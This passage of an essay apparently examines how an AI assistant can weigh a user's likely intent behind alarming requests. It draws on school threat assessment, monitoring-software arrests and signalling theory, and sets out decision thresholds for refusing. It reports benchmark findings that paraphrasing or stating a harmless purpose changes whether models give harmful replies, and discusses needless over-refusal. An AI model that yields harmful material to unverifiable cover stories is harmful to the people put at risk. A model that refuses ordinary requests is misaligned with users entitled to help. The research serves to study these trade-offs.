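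Experiments have found that peers slightly change the risks teenagers take in games, mostly when the peers seem to want risk. It is an inference that friends also lead teenagers to send more shocking requests to a chatbot, and a further inference that such requests are less likely to come from someone planning harm. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned teenagers to use a chatbot alone or with friends and compared what they typed, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

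Some indirect evidence supports the first inference. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed about breaking chatbots' rules enjoyed having an audience, but the interviewees weren't a sample of teenagers.

A request made for a screenshot is a harder case than one made with a friend on the sofa, because the writer may be alone and only imagining how people will react. *Expectations of Social Consequences Impact Anticipated Involvement in Health-Risk Behavior During Adolescence* (Andrews, Flournoy and colleagues, 2020) studied such expectations in 122 people aged 11 to 17. Participants said how likely they were to do risky things in the next six months, such as drinking heavily or breaking the law, and whether others would like them more or less for it. Those who expected to be liked more for doing something risky were also more likely to expect to do it. The link was stronger among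 those whose peers bullied them more.

This is a correlation between two sets of answers, so the influence could run the other way. A boy who already intends to get drunk may persuade himself that everyone will approve. Slagter and colleagues tested the effect of a later audience directly by telling about half of their pupils that a friend and a popular classmate would see their choices. This made no significant difference to how far pupils followed their classmates. But the pupils were choosing a number of cards, which few people would share to make their friends laugh.

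Even if an assistant could tell that a user was with friends, it couldn't assume the request was safer. The presence of friends makes it more plausible that the request is a joke and less likely that the user means harm. But friends who encourage risk may also make someone more willing to act, and teenagers often break the law together. Someone who asks how to make poisonous gas because three friends dared him to may not want to hurt anyone, but he could still fill a kitchen with it.

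### A question to ChatGPT in Florida

In September 2025, a 13-year-old boy at a middle school in Volusia County, Florida, asked ChatGPT "how to kill my friend" on a school device during class. Gaggle, a program the school used to monitor pupils' computers, flagged the question and alerted a campus police officer, who found and detained the boy. He said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Police arrested him and took him to the county's juvenile facility, according to NDTV's *How To Kill My Friend*.

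The school's software raised the alarm, not OpenAI. The case is therefore evidence of how a school and a sheriff's office handle an alarming question, but it reveals very little about how an AI company would have judged the same words.

Trolling a friend usually requires the friend to notice. If the boy had shown the friend his screen, the question would make sense as a tasteless joke. If he had typed it secretly, that explanation would be weaker, though he could have been planning to show the friend afterwards. An officer can investigate by asking the friend, reading the rest of the chat and finding out whether the boy has access to a weapon, whereas ChatGPT could not see who was sitting next to him.

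The boy's explanation proves little by itself, because a boy with a real plan would have reason to say the same thing. The question doesn't prove he had a plan either. It doesn't mention a method, time or place, and NDTV's account includes no sign that he had made preparations.

The deputies had good reason to have other recent cases in mind. Over five days that month, they had arrested four other children in the county, aged 11 to 15, according to WESH's *Four kids in Volusia County accused of making school threats* (2025). One was an 11-year-old at the same school who had written a "kill list" on his desk, apparently because he was angry and having a bad day. Another, aged 15, had typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun and shoot a fellow student. Gaggle flagged that message too. He said he didn't mean it and was angry about being picked on. Deputies said a third, aged 13,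 had sent other pupils a video of himself loading a gun, along with rap lyrics about killing.

The boy in the video had a gun within reach, which is a much better reason for urgency than anything in the ChatGPT question. But an officer who has just dealt with him will probably be less convinced when the next boy says he was "just trolling." The sheriff's office called the ChatGPT question "Another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus." On that view, the boy who asked it was at fault for the disruption, whatever he had meant.

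Technology companies sometimes report users to the authorities themselves. In the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The small audience she had chosen might well have recognised the joke, but the people who acted on it weren't part of that audience.

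### A joke among friends in Tennessee

The Associated Press report also covers the arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023. She was chatting with classmates through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

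Police arrested her that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit against the school system that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had a psychologist assess her. Her mother called the message wrong and stupid but said the context made clear it wasn't a threat.

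The message named a day and a group of victims, but the friend had brought up Thursday, and the supposed victims came from the teasing. Without that context, the message looks more serious than the question in Florida, because such details usually make a threat more credible. On the published account, it was at most what school threat assessors call a transient threat, with no lasting intent behind it, though it was still offensive and could have frightened a Mexican classmate who saw it.

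The people responding to the alert in Tennessee also had access to context that ChatGPT lacked in Florida. The written record included the girl's audience, and anyone could have read the messages leading up to hers. Better detection of alarming words wouldn't have helped, since her words were alarming. Somebody needed to read the conversation and weigh it properly before the police took her away.

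Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as the company intended, which was to find early signs of trouble and step in before the police became involved. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His position is reasonable, but it also suits a company whose product had set off the arrest. The law gave the school little discretion to do as he wished. Earlier in 2023, Tennessee had passed a zero-tolerance law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police.

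### False alarms and the case for checking every alert

Lurye reports that school monitoring software companies in the United States keep their false-alarm rates largely private, so the public can see figures only where a school district has kept its own.

In one such district, Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to records the Associated Press obtained. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Staff called pupils in a photography class to the principal's office after the software wrongly flagged their work for nudity. A former pupil said it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

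The officials therefore took more than 400 of the alerts seriously. The number of dangerous pupils may be lower, because the software also looks for signs of self-harm, bullying and abuse, and an alert that an official takes seriously can still be wrong. The records also can't show how many real threats the software missed.

In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lawrence had more than twice as many in less than a quarter of the time. The districts may have used different settings, or staff in Polk County may have passed on only the more serious alerts. In either case, a single false-alarm rate for the software would be misleading. The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets the authorities order a mental health evaluation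 for someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. These figures don't show how many of those children were in danger.

Schools and software companies have a serious case for acting on every alert. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lightspeed Systems, which makes a rival program, says its software helps understaffed schools notice early signs of bullying, self-harm, violence or abuse. A pupil who means to hurt someone may write the same sentence as one who is joking, and may claim to have been joking when an adult asks. If staff can check an alert by reading the conversation and talking to the pupil for ten minutes, preventing one death may well justify hundreds of false alarms. A member of the Lawrence school board described this as "the trade for the greater good".

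The strength of that case depends on what people do in response to an alert. Reading the messages before a joke and asking the child about it take little effort, and they give the adults some of the information that the child's friends already had. An arrest harms the child far more, and evidence that justifies a conversation may fall far short of justifying an arrest.

Software that monitors everything pupils type also picks up words they never meant anyone to read. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software had already picked it up, and according to a student journalist there, "they were taken away like five minutes later". The pupils may have deleted the message because they thought better of it, or because they feared getting caught.

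## What a request can reveal about intent

A detail in a message is evidence of harmful intent only if people who mean harm include it more often than people who don't. Alarming words can easily fail this test. If novelists write "toxic gas" as often as poisoners do, the phrase doesn't help an assistant tell them apart. Nobody seems to have measured how often each group uses particular words or details in a chat. Companies therefore have to rely on reasoning and on the nearest equivalent research, which is about threats that children make at school.

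### Topic, detail and named targets

The topic of a request is weak evidence of intent, because many people are interested in poisons, explosives and murder. Schools have faced a similar problem in using personal traits to identify dangerous pupils. After a series of American school shootings in the 1990s, the FBI and the Secret Service studied the attackers and found that they were often angry, depressed victims of bullying. Many other pupils also fit that description, so both agencies warned schools against profiling, according to *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2020).

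The topic affects how much damage a wrong judgement could do, so it makes sense to answer questions about explosives more carefully than questions about stink bombs. But the greater potential for damage is a poor reason to think worse of the person asking.

Specific details can be better evidence, depending on what they concern. A person might ask about quantities of gas out of curiosity, but wouldn't need to know when a flatmate showers. Questions about one person's routine, or about how to keep that person from noticing, have fewer harmless explanations, though the user could be writing a crime novel. Details can also mislead completely, as they did in the case of the girl in Tennessee.

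A named target is probably the most worrying detail a single message can contain. The cleaner, the parent and the ten-year-old with the volcano have no need to name anyone. But people also name their friends in jokes, as the boy in Florida apparently did, and sometimes the person named is the danger. A frightened woman might mention both a person and a method when she asks whether her husband could be poisoning her with something from the garage.

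The absence of such details offers little reassurance. Someone planning to poison a flatmate can easily avoid mentioning the flatmate, and most people who ask about toxic gas presumably don't mention a target, whatever they intend. A named target should therefore raise suspicion much more than a missing one lowers it.

### Persistence and change

People keep asking after a refusal for many reasons. A poisoner still needs the answer, but so does a novelist or a parent, and someone testing the assistant for fun may treat the refusal as a challenge.

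Persistence reveals more about intent after the assistant has given a partial answer. Suppose a man says he is cleaning his bathroom, and the assistant tells him which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident. He now has everything he needs for cleaning. If he keeps asking how much gas the products would produce when mixed, he wants the answer for some other reason.

The time between attempts matters too. Someone who rephrases a question five times in five minutes may only be annoyed with the answers, while someone who comes back to it on five different days has a lasting interest. School threat assessors count repetition over time as a sign that a threat is serious. But a lasting interest can also be harmless, since a novelist may ask about the same fictional murder for months.

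A conversation can also move in a worrying direction, for example when a user asks about limescale, then about fumes, and then brings up a flatmate's schedule. But the assistant's own replies may have prompted some of these turns, and someone carefully planning harm can hide the pattern by spreading the questions over several chats or several companies' assistants.

An earlier judgement about someone's intent can become out of date. *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026), from the American research nonprofit CNA, describes several attacks in which a team had assessed the attacker months earlier and found no threat of violence. Nobody repeated the assessment when new concerns arose. An AI assistant that remembers past chats could make the same mistake if it took a user's harmless history as proof that the user means no harm today.

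### Why a stated purpose is cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. "I'm cleaning the bathroom," typed to an AI assistant, is cheap talk. Someone planning to poison a person can type it as easily as someone who is cleaning, and has a strong reason to do so if it leads to a fuller answer.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey information when the speaker and the listener want sufficiently similar things. An honest cleaner wants advice that suits the job, and the assistant is trying to give it, so the cleaner has good reason to describe the job accurately. The assistant can then talk about ventilation and rinsing instead of plot and dialogue. Some people who mean harm also won't bother to lie. A stated purpose is therefore quite good evidence of what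 kind of answer would help an honest user, but much weaker evidence that the user is honest.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is usually more believable. Someone who tells an assistant that they want to put a flatmate in hospital, for example, makes the assistant less likely to help. But someone who is joking or testing the assistant wants a reaction, so the same admission doesn't go against their interests.

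Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market explains what would make a signal more reliable. In his model, a degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing, as long as studying is harder for less able workers. More generally, a signal separates two groups when it is much harder for one group to send than for the other.

A long, courteous explanation fails that condition, because a liar can produce one in seconds, with another chatbot's help if necessary. A login that a hospital gives only to its staff is better evidence, since a poisoner would have to get a job there or steal a password. An account on which somebody has worked on the same novel for a year is also hard to fake quickly. A partial answer can help in a similar way, because the cleaner loses nothing by settling for it, while the poisoner doesn't get the information he came for.

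None of these signals proves that a person is harmless. The hospital login confirms that the user works there, but some hospital staff have poisoned people. The novelist may have a real grudge against her flatmate. The poisoner may thank the assistant for a partial answer and then try another assistant. Checks also burden honest users. If an assistant demanded credentials before discussing bleach, it would turn away the parent clearing out the cupboard, who has none, and collect personal information from everyone else.

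### How schools assess threats

School threat assessment is probably the human practice closest to judging an alarming request. A team that typically includes an administrator, a psychologist or counsellor, and a police officer has to decide whether a pupil's words reflect a real intention. The Secret Service first developed the method to assess people who threatened public officials. In 2001 the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia designed a version for schools, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Focusing on threats made sense because almost all the school attackers the FBI and the Secret Service studied had told somebody beforehand, usually another pupil.

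Cornell sets out five steps:

1. **Evaluate the threat.** The team interviews witnesses and usually the pupil, writes down the exact words, and considers the circumstances. If nothing the pupil said or did suggests an intent to harm someone, the case ends as no threat.
2. **Try to resolve it as transient.** If the pupil takes the threat back, or gives a convincing explanation or apology, the team can close the case, with counselling or other help if the pupil needs it.
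3. **Respond to a substantive threat.** The team protects the intended victim, warns the victim and both sets of parents, and tries to resolve the conflict. A threat to hit or fight someone goes no further than this.
4. **Carry out a safety evaluation.** This is for threats to kill, rape or cause very serious injury with a weapon. A mental health professional interviews the pupil, and the police look for evidence of planning.
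5. **Put a safety plan into effect.** The team stays in contact with the pupil and changes the plan if it isn't working.

A transient threat carries no real intent to harm. A pupil may shout "I'm gonna kill you" as a joke, during a game, or in a burst of anger that soon passes. A substantive threat poses a continuing risk. Cornell's examples include a pupil who threatens to stab a classmate and has a knife in her backpack, and one who says "I'll get you next time" after a fight and refuses mediation.

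Ken Strong and Cornell list the warning signs in a 2008 study in the Virginia Youth Violence Project's *Threat Assessment Research Publications*. A threat is more likely to be substantive if it contains plausible details such as a victim, time, place and method, if the pupil has repeated it or told several people, or if there is a plan. Other signs are physical evidence, such as a weapon or a list of victims, and recruiting accomplices. Inviting other pupils to watch the attack is also a sign. It makes a joke less plausible, even though having an audience for the remark itself makes one more plausible.

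Any one of these signs can lead the team to presume that the threat is substantive, though none is conclusive. If the team remains unsure, it must treat the threat as substantive. This rule makes sense for a school, which handles a limited number of threats and can respond to a doubtful one by talking to parents and monitoring two pupils. An assistant would have to apply it to enormous numbers of questions, most of which contain no threat.

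Assessors have a great advantage over an assistant because they can interview the person and check the answers. The guidelines suggest seven open questions, including what the pupil meant, how the other person probably felt, and what the pupil is going to do now. The assessor can compare the answers with what witnesses say, speak to the parents, look at the pupil's records, and see the pupil again the next day, so there is a fair chance of discovering a lie. An assistant can ask a user the same questions, but it has only the user's typed replies to go on.

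Under these guidelines, the case of the 13-year-old in Florida could have ended at the second step if his trolling story had held up.

### How often violence followed

The first trials were encouraging. In 2004 Cornell, Sheras and colleagues reported on 188 threats in 35 schools over one school year. The teams resolved 70% as transient. The schools expelled only three pupils, and in follow-up interviews principals reported no threats that had been carried out.

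Memphis was a harder test, because its school system had 118,000 pupils and the team there saw only those whose behaviour had already led to a suspension of at least four days. The team assessed 209 threats and classified about half as substantive. Again, nobody reported that a pupil had carried out a threat. Strong and Cornell were reasonably certain that no pupil had carried out a threat to kill, shoot or stab someone, but conceded that a pupil could have hit somebody without the school finding out.

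Larger and more recent studies have found considerably more violence. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases in Florida, of which 1,533 (10.9%) led to an attack. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 2,349 cases in five states, of which 234 (10%) led to violence. The table gives the rates for each kind of threat from Daviess (2026), a review in *BTAM* of what happens to pupils after an assessment.

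| How the team classified the threat | Attacks, five states | Attacks, Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Serious substantive (to hit or fight) | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Very serious substantive (to kill or gravely injure) | 29.2% | 30.2% |

These figures include attempts that somebody stopped, 57 of the 234 in the five-state study. Pupils carried out the other 177, of which 102 injured nobody and seven caused serious injury. In Florida, 38 cases, or about one in 370, involved a serious injury. So the early trials made violence of any kind look rarer than it is, perhaps because schools didn't hear about every scuffle. Serious harm after an assessment is still very uncommon.

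In Florida, the odds of an attack were about 12 or 13 times higher when the team judged a threat to be substantive than when it judged that there was no threat. The pupil's background mattered far less. The odds were 1.25 times as high for pupils in high school, and 1.80 times as high for those receiving free or reduced-price meals. This supports the FBI's and Secret Service's advice to look at what pupils have said and done instead of what kind of pupils they are.

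But transient threats can still lead to attacks. Suppose 70 of every 100 threats are transient, as in the first trial, and the Florida attack rates apply. Transient threats would then lead to about five attacks and substantive threats to about nine, so roughly a third of the attacks would follow threats that a team had considered harmless. Some of the pupils who made those threats may have meant them, and others may have become angry again later.

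The rates are also hard to interpret because the teams tried to prevent the attacks they expected. Without the warnings and safety plans, more of the substantive threats might have ended in violence, which would make the teams' judgements look even more accurate. But staff may also have watched the pupils who made those threats more closely, and so recorded more of what they did.

Assessors don't always agree on whether a threat is transient or substantive. In *Distinction between transient and substantive student threats*, a study of 844 cases in Virginia, researchers reclassified 148 of the threats from written accounts and agreed with the schools 70% of the time. Adjusted for chance, the agreement score was 0.53, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may be because the schools could talk to the pupils, while the researchers had only text. The same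 study found that pupils were 36 times more likely to try to carry out a substantive threat than a transient one, but this estimate is imprecise because they tried to carry out only about 21 of the threats (2.5%).

The proportion of serious threats depends heavily on which cases reach the assessor. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined the psychiatric files of 77 adolescents who had threatened a school massacre. Only three had done it as a joke. Twenty had made preparations, but the files recorded a clear intention in only 14, so even in psychiatric files, preparations and apparent intention didn't always match.

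Cornell took part in most of the American research, including both large 2026 studies. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2024) discloses that he has a financial interest in training schools to use the guidelines. The 2026 results are somewhat more convincing because they are less favorable than the early ones, but independent studies would be valuable.

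Interviews and records don't prevent every disaster. In 2013 a pupil near Denver killed another pupil and himself after a team had rated him a "low-level risk". According to Daviess, the attacker had a significant history of threatening behaviour, and the assessment did not account for all the available information.

### The same task with different purposes

Researchers can test how well a model responds to signs of intent by keeping a task the same and changing the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), released in July, does this with 115 sets of prompts, each containing three versions of one task. The benign version has a plainly harmless purpose and the malicious version has a plainly harmful one. The dual-use version is ambiguous because it fits either purpose. A set about household chemicals might include a parent asking how to store them safely, someone asking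 how to hurt a flatmate with them, and someone asking only what happens when the chemicals mix.

Matching the harmless and harmful versions of a prompt prevents a misleading result. If researchers collect the two kinds separately, the harmful prompts may be longer or more technical, and a model that only reacts to technical language would then appear to recognise intent.

Each set also has four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt, for a total of 805 prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, starting mostly from an existing collection of unsafe requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the purposes were clear and the versions matched. Four computer science students then reviewed every set. They accepted 97.8% of the dual-use prompts as having both plausible harmless and harmful uses, and thought 92.8% of the sets sounded human.

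Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each dual-use request and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the replies. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

That last figure is the most relevant to intent, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and so should hardly change anyone's estimate of what the user wants. If paraphrasing a request changes whether a model's reply is safe, the model is reacting to something other than the user's likely purpose. Some of the changes may be random, however, because most of the models ran on settings that can produce different replies to the same words. A model that refused every request would also be safe every time, so a safe reply doesn't prove that a model understood the user's purpose.

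The models were also most likely to stay safe across all three versions when the user asked for a plan or a procedure, and less likely when the user wanted an explanation or help with something that wasn't working. Perhaps a request for steps looks more dangerous than a request for an explanation, even when the explanation would be just as useful to a poisoner.

Misreading the request explained only some of the unsafe replies to dual-use prompts. For each unsafe reply, the researchers showed the model the prompt again and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models often chose a full answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often recognised that the request needed limits, though they had applied none in their original replies.

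The grading has weaknesses. The researchers compared the automated grader with people on 120 replies, all from one model. On the dual-use prompts, its harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater measured against the others. It apparently tended to score harm too low, so the true number of unsafe replies could be higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 20 models it graded.

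A more basic limitation is that the labels describe the intent expressed in a prompt, which may differ from the sender's actual intent. Every malicious prompt in the test reveals its purpose, but a real poisoner can send the benign version. OpenSafeIntent therefore tests whether models respond sensibly to the purpose a message expresses, not whether they recognise someone who is hiding their purpose.

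### When the user explains

Another test, CarryOnBench, examines what happens when a harmless user first sounds alarming and then explains. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues published it in April 2026 in *Useless but Safe?*, pairing each of 398 requests that look harmful with a harmless purpose. In their main example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media turns out to be taking a marketing course.

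For each request, the researchers used several AI models to draw up a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, leaving out anything that could enable harm. A model's score is the share of the checklist it supplies. The researchers tested 14 models in 5,970 conversations. Another model played the user and followed a fixed sequence of moves, such as explaining the purpose, complaining about the refusal, or just writing "I see, okay."

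The first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the first message also stated the purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models could have supplied the missing information but withheld it because they misjudged the user's intent. That's probably true in many cases, since the models sometimes refused outright. But a model can also score badly because the question doesn't show what the user needs. For example, someone who heard only a question about impersonating a celebrity wouldn't think to explain how brands develop a tone of voice, even if they trusted the person asking.

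When the simulated user followed up by explaining the purpose of the request, the next reply scored 16.4 percentage points above the model's average. When the user instead complained or rephrased the request without adding information, the reply scored 7.1 points below average and was no less harmful. An honest person who gets annoyed at a refusal therefore tends to get less help than one who calmly gives a reason.

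The results also show why unverifiable explanations are a practical problem. When users gave a harmless purpose, models produced more useful material but also more harmful material. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.9% of first replies crossed the researchers' threshold for harm, and 12.2% of full conversations included at least one reply that did. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the corresponding figures were 9.4% and 65%. Some of the rise occurred because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. But harm scores rose less in conversations where the user never explained, so the explanations seem to have contributed too. The models gave some of these users more than their stated purpose required, and a liar could have given the same explanations.

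CarryOnBench can't measure how often such lies would work, because its simulated users always mean well. A model that believed everybody would do very well on the checklist, although the test does record harmful replies. The conversations are also artificial, though most human raters found 82% of the simulated user's messages natural. AI models graded both helpfulness and harm.

Newer models released since both tests may do better. There is some evidence of how such judgements arise inside a model. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues found in September 2026 that a small open model's internal estimate of its user's intent affected whether it refused a request, even when the request stayed the same.

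### Identical messages

To include dishonest users in CarryOnBench, researchers could pair every simulated student on a marketing course with a fraudster who tells the same story. The two conversations would be identical, so no model could score well by trusting the student and refusing the fraudster.

The same limit applies outside the laboratory. Suppose two people open new accounts and ask how much gas bleach and ammonia produce in a small bathroom. Both say they are writing a novel, but one of them is lying and wants to hurt his flatmate. If the text and all the context are identical, no reader can tell the two apart, not even an expert threat assessor. A better model can make better use of small differences between requests, but that does not help when the requests are the same.

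The assistant can ask about the book. If the second man has no plausible answer, the two conversations will no longer be identical. If he invents a convincing chapter, the assistant still can't tell the two men apart. It could answer one and refuse the other at random, but that choice would have nothing to do with their intent. Otherwise, it has to respond the same way to everyone who sends that message in that context, whether they are novelists or poisoners.

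## Base rates and decision thresholds

Even when an assistant can't tell whether a message comes from a novelist or a poisoner, a simple rule can help it choose the response with the best average outcome across everyone who sends that message.

### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that the sender means harm, given the request and its context. Anthropic's suggestion that its models imagine a thousand people sending the same message is one way to picture it. Let *H* be the expected harm from answering a harmful user, and *B* the benefit that a harmless user loses when the assistant refuses. The rule takes four steps:

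1. Answering does harm only if the user is harmful, so its average cost is *pH*.
2. Refusing has a cost only if the user is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*B*.
3. The assistant should therefore refuse when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.
4. Rearranging gives *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose that telling a harmful user how much gas comes from mixing bleach and ammonia is 400 times as bad as refusing to tell a harmless one. The threshold is then 1/401, so the assistant should refuse if more than about 0.25% of senders mean harm.

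*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who devised it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Legal theorists have applied it to trials. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. A needless refusal does far less harm than a wrongful conviction, so an AI system can refuse at a much lower probability of harmful intent. Reporting someone to the police is closer to the courtroom case and calls for a higher threshold.

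People don't necessarily follow the rule, even when lives depend on it. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found that the calculated threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis was around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would want a probability of at least 20–50%, possibly because they feel worse about harm they cause by treating someone than about harm they allow by not treating them. AI companies may well have the opposite bias and refuse too readily, because a single harmful answer can make headlines while needless refusals mostly go unnoticed.

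### Which harms to count

*H* should include only the harm that an answer adds. For the warning about bleach and ammonia, which is already on the bottle, *H* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, so the assistant should give the warning even if most people who ask mean harm. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should likewise not withhold freely available information because of its topic alone if its help would add negligible "uplift", meaning extra ability to cause harm.

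*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, sets a stricter standard. A response fails if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it than before. By that standard, a response fails even if it only tells a poisoner something he could have found elsewhere in ten seconds. *H* instead compares answering with refusing, and in his case the difference is about ten seconds.

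Free availability reduces *B* too, since harmless people can look elsewhere. But *B* stays above zero, because a parent who gets a refusal may give up looking and mix the two products.

The rule also leaves out users who mean no harm but hurt themselves or others by accident. If the assistant refuses to help a careless experimenter like Copeland, he may miss an interesting afternoon but avoid a serious injury to his hands. A company can subtract the expected harm from such accidents when it estimates *B*. If the result is negative, the assistant should refuse even if nobody who asks means harm.

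Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. Suppose one sender in 1,000 means harm, and one in ten of those would use the answer. *H* already includes that one-in-ten chance, so if the company also lowered *p* to one in 10,000, it would underestimate the danger tenfold.

### What a flag is worth

The same arithmetic applies to automated systems that flag users for review. A company might have 10 million users, of whom one in 100,000 means harm, and a detector that catches 95% of the harmful users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

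Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users mean harm. A detector that catches 95% of harmful users and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged users would mean harm. At ChatGPT's size, the same detector would flag about 1.2 million harmless people.

It's easy to confuse the 95% chance that the detector flags a harmful user with the 1% chance that a flagged user is harmful.

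The imaginary detector is extremely good. It is 950 times as likely to flag a harmful user as a harmless one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violent re-arrest have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio has to be at least 99 when 1% of people are dangerous, and about 100,000 when one in 100,000 is. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the detector's scores can't solve the problem, because it doesn't change who ranks as more suspicious than whom.

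The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a similar case, in which an agency tests 10,000 employees and ten of them are spies. Even if the lie detector were more accurate than real ones, setting it to catch eight of the ten spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If the agency gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, most of those who failed would be guilty, because the base rate would be 500 times higher.

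A flag can still be useful, because it raises the chance that a user means harm from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That may well justify having an employee read the conversation. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users among those flagged and wrongly escalate 1% of the harmless ones. They would escalate about 86 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones, a far better ratio than among all flagged users. But if the reviewers react to the same alarming words as the detector, they will repeat many of its mistakes.

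If the company skipped the review and reported every flagged user to the police, it would in effect be assuming that failing to report a dangerous person is at least 105 times as bad as reporting a harmless one. Some people might accept that ratio when a life is at stake, but a report does good only if the police can act on it.

### The same question from an adult and a teenager

How strongly a question suggests harmful intent also depends on how often harmless people ask it. As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 adults and one in 10,000 teenagers mean harm, and half of those who mean harm in each group send a particular provocative question. Suppose 1% of harmless adults also send it, along with 5% of harmless teenagers, who are more inclined to try it for fun.

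| Out of 1 million people | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful users who send the question | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless users who send the question | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Chance that a sender means harm | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The question is weaker evidence against a teenager because so many harmless teenagers send it. At the earlier threshold of 0.25%, the assistant should refuse the adult and answer the teenager, the reverse of what most people would expect.

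The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that harmful intent is equally common in both groups. If it were five times as common among teenagers, 250 teenagers with harmful intent would send the question, and the chance that a sender had harmful intent would be about 0.5% in both groups. The research on adolescent risk taking can't settle this, because it didn't measure harmful intent.

Age may also change *H*. If a harmful teenager would do five times as much damage with the answer, perhaps by acting more impulsively, the teenage threshold would fall to about 0.05%, and the assistant should refuse teenagers too. If teenagers found it harder to get what they needed, *H* would fall and the threshold would rise.

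### More than two responses

A company can extend the rule to responses other than a full answer or a refusal by estimating the average loss from each response and choosing the one with the lowest. The table uses the senders from the age example and counts a harmless user's loss from a refusal as 1. It assumes that a bounded answer removes 95% of the harm and keeps 80% of the benefit.

| Response | Cost if the user is harmful | Cost if the user is harmless | Average cost, adults (*p* = 0.5%) | Average cost, teenagers (*p* = 0.1%) |
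|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 400 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Bounded answer | 20 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bounded answer is best for both groups, so the assistant no longer needs to know the sender's age. On these figures, the bounded answer is best when *p* is between about 0.05% and 3.8%.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question works like a medical test. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a test makes sense only if its result could change what the doctor does. Testing is therefore useful only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should do nothing even after a positive test, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat even after a negative test. For possible tuberculosis in stable hospital patients with HIV, de Rooij and colleagues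 report thresholds of about 8% and 97%, a wide range because the test is good.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI assistants. The value of a question is how much better the assistant expects to do by hearing the reply first than by acting immediately. It should ask only if that value outweighs the user's time and effort.

Suppose 100,000 adults have sent the provocative question, 500 of them mean harm, and the assistant can only answer fully or refuse. It asks each of them what the information is for. 90% of the harmless people and half of those who mean harm reply convincingly. Among those who convince the assistant, the chance of harm falls from 0.5% to 0.28%, which is still above the threshold of 0.25%. The assistant would refuse everyone whatever they replied, so there is no point in asking what the information is for.

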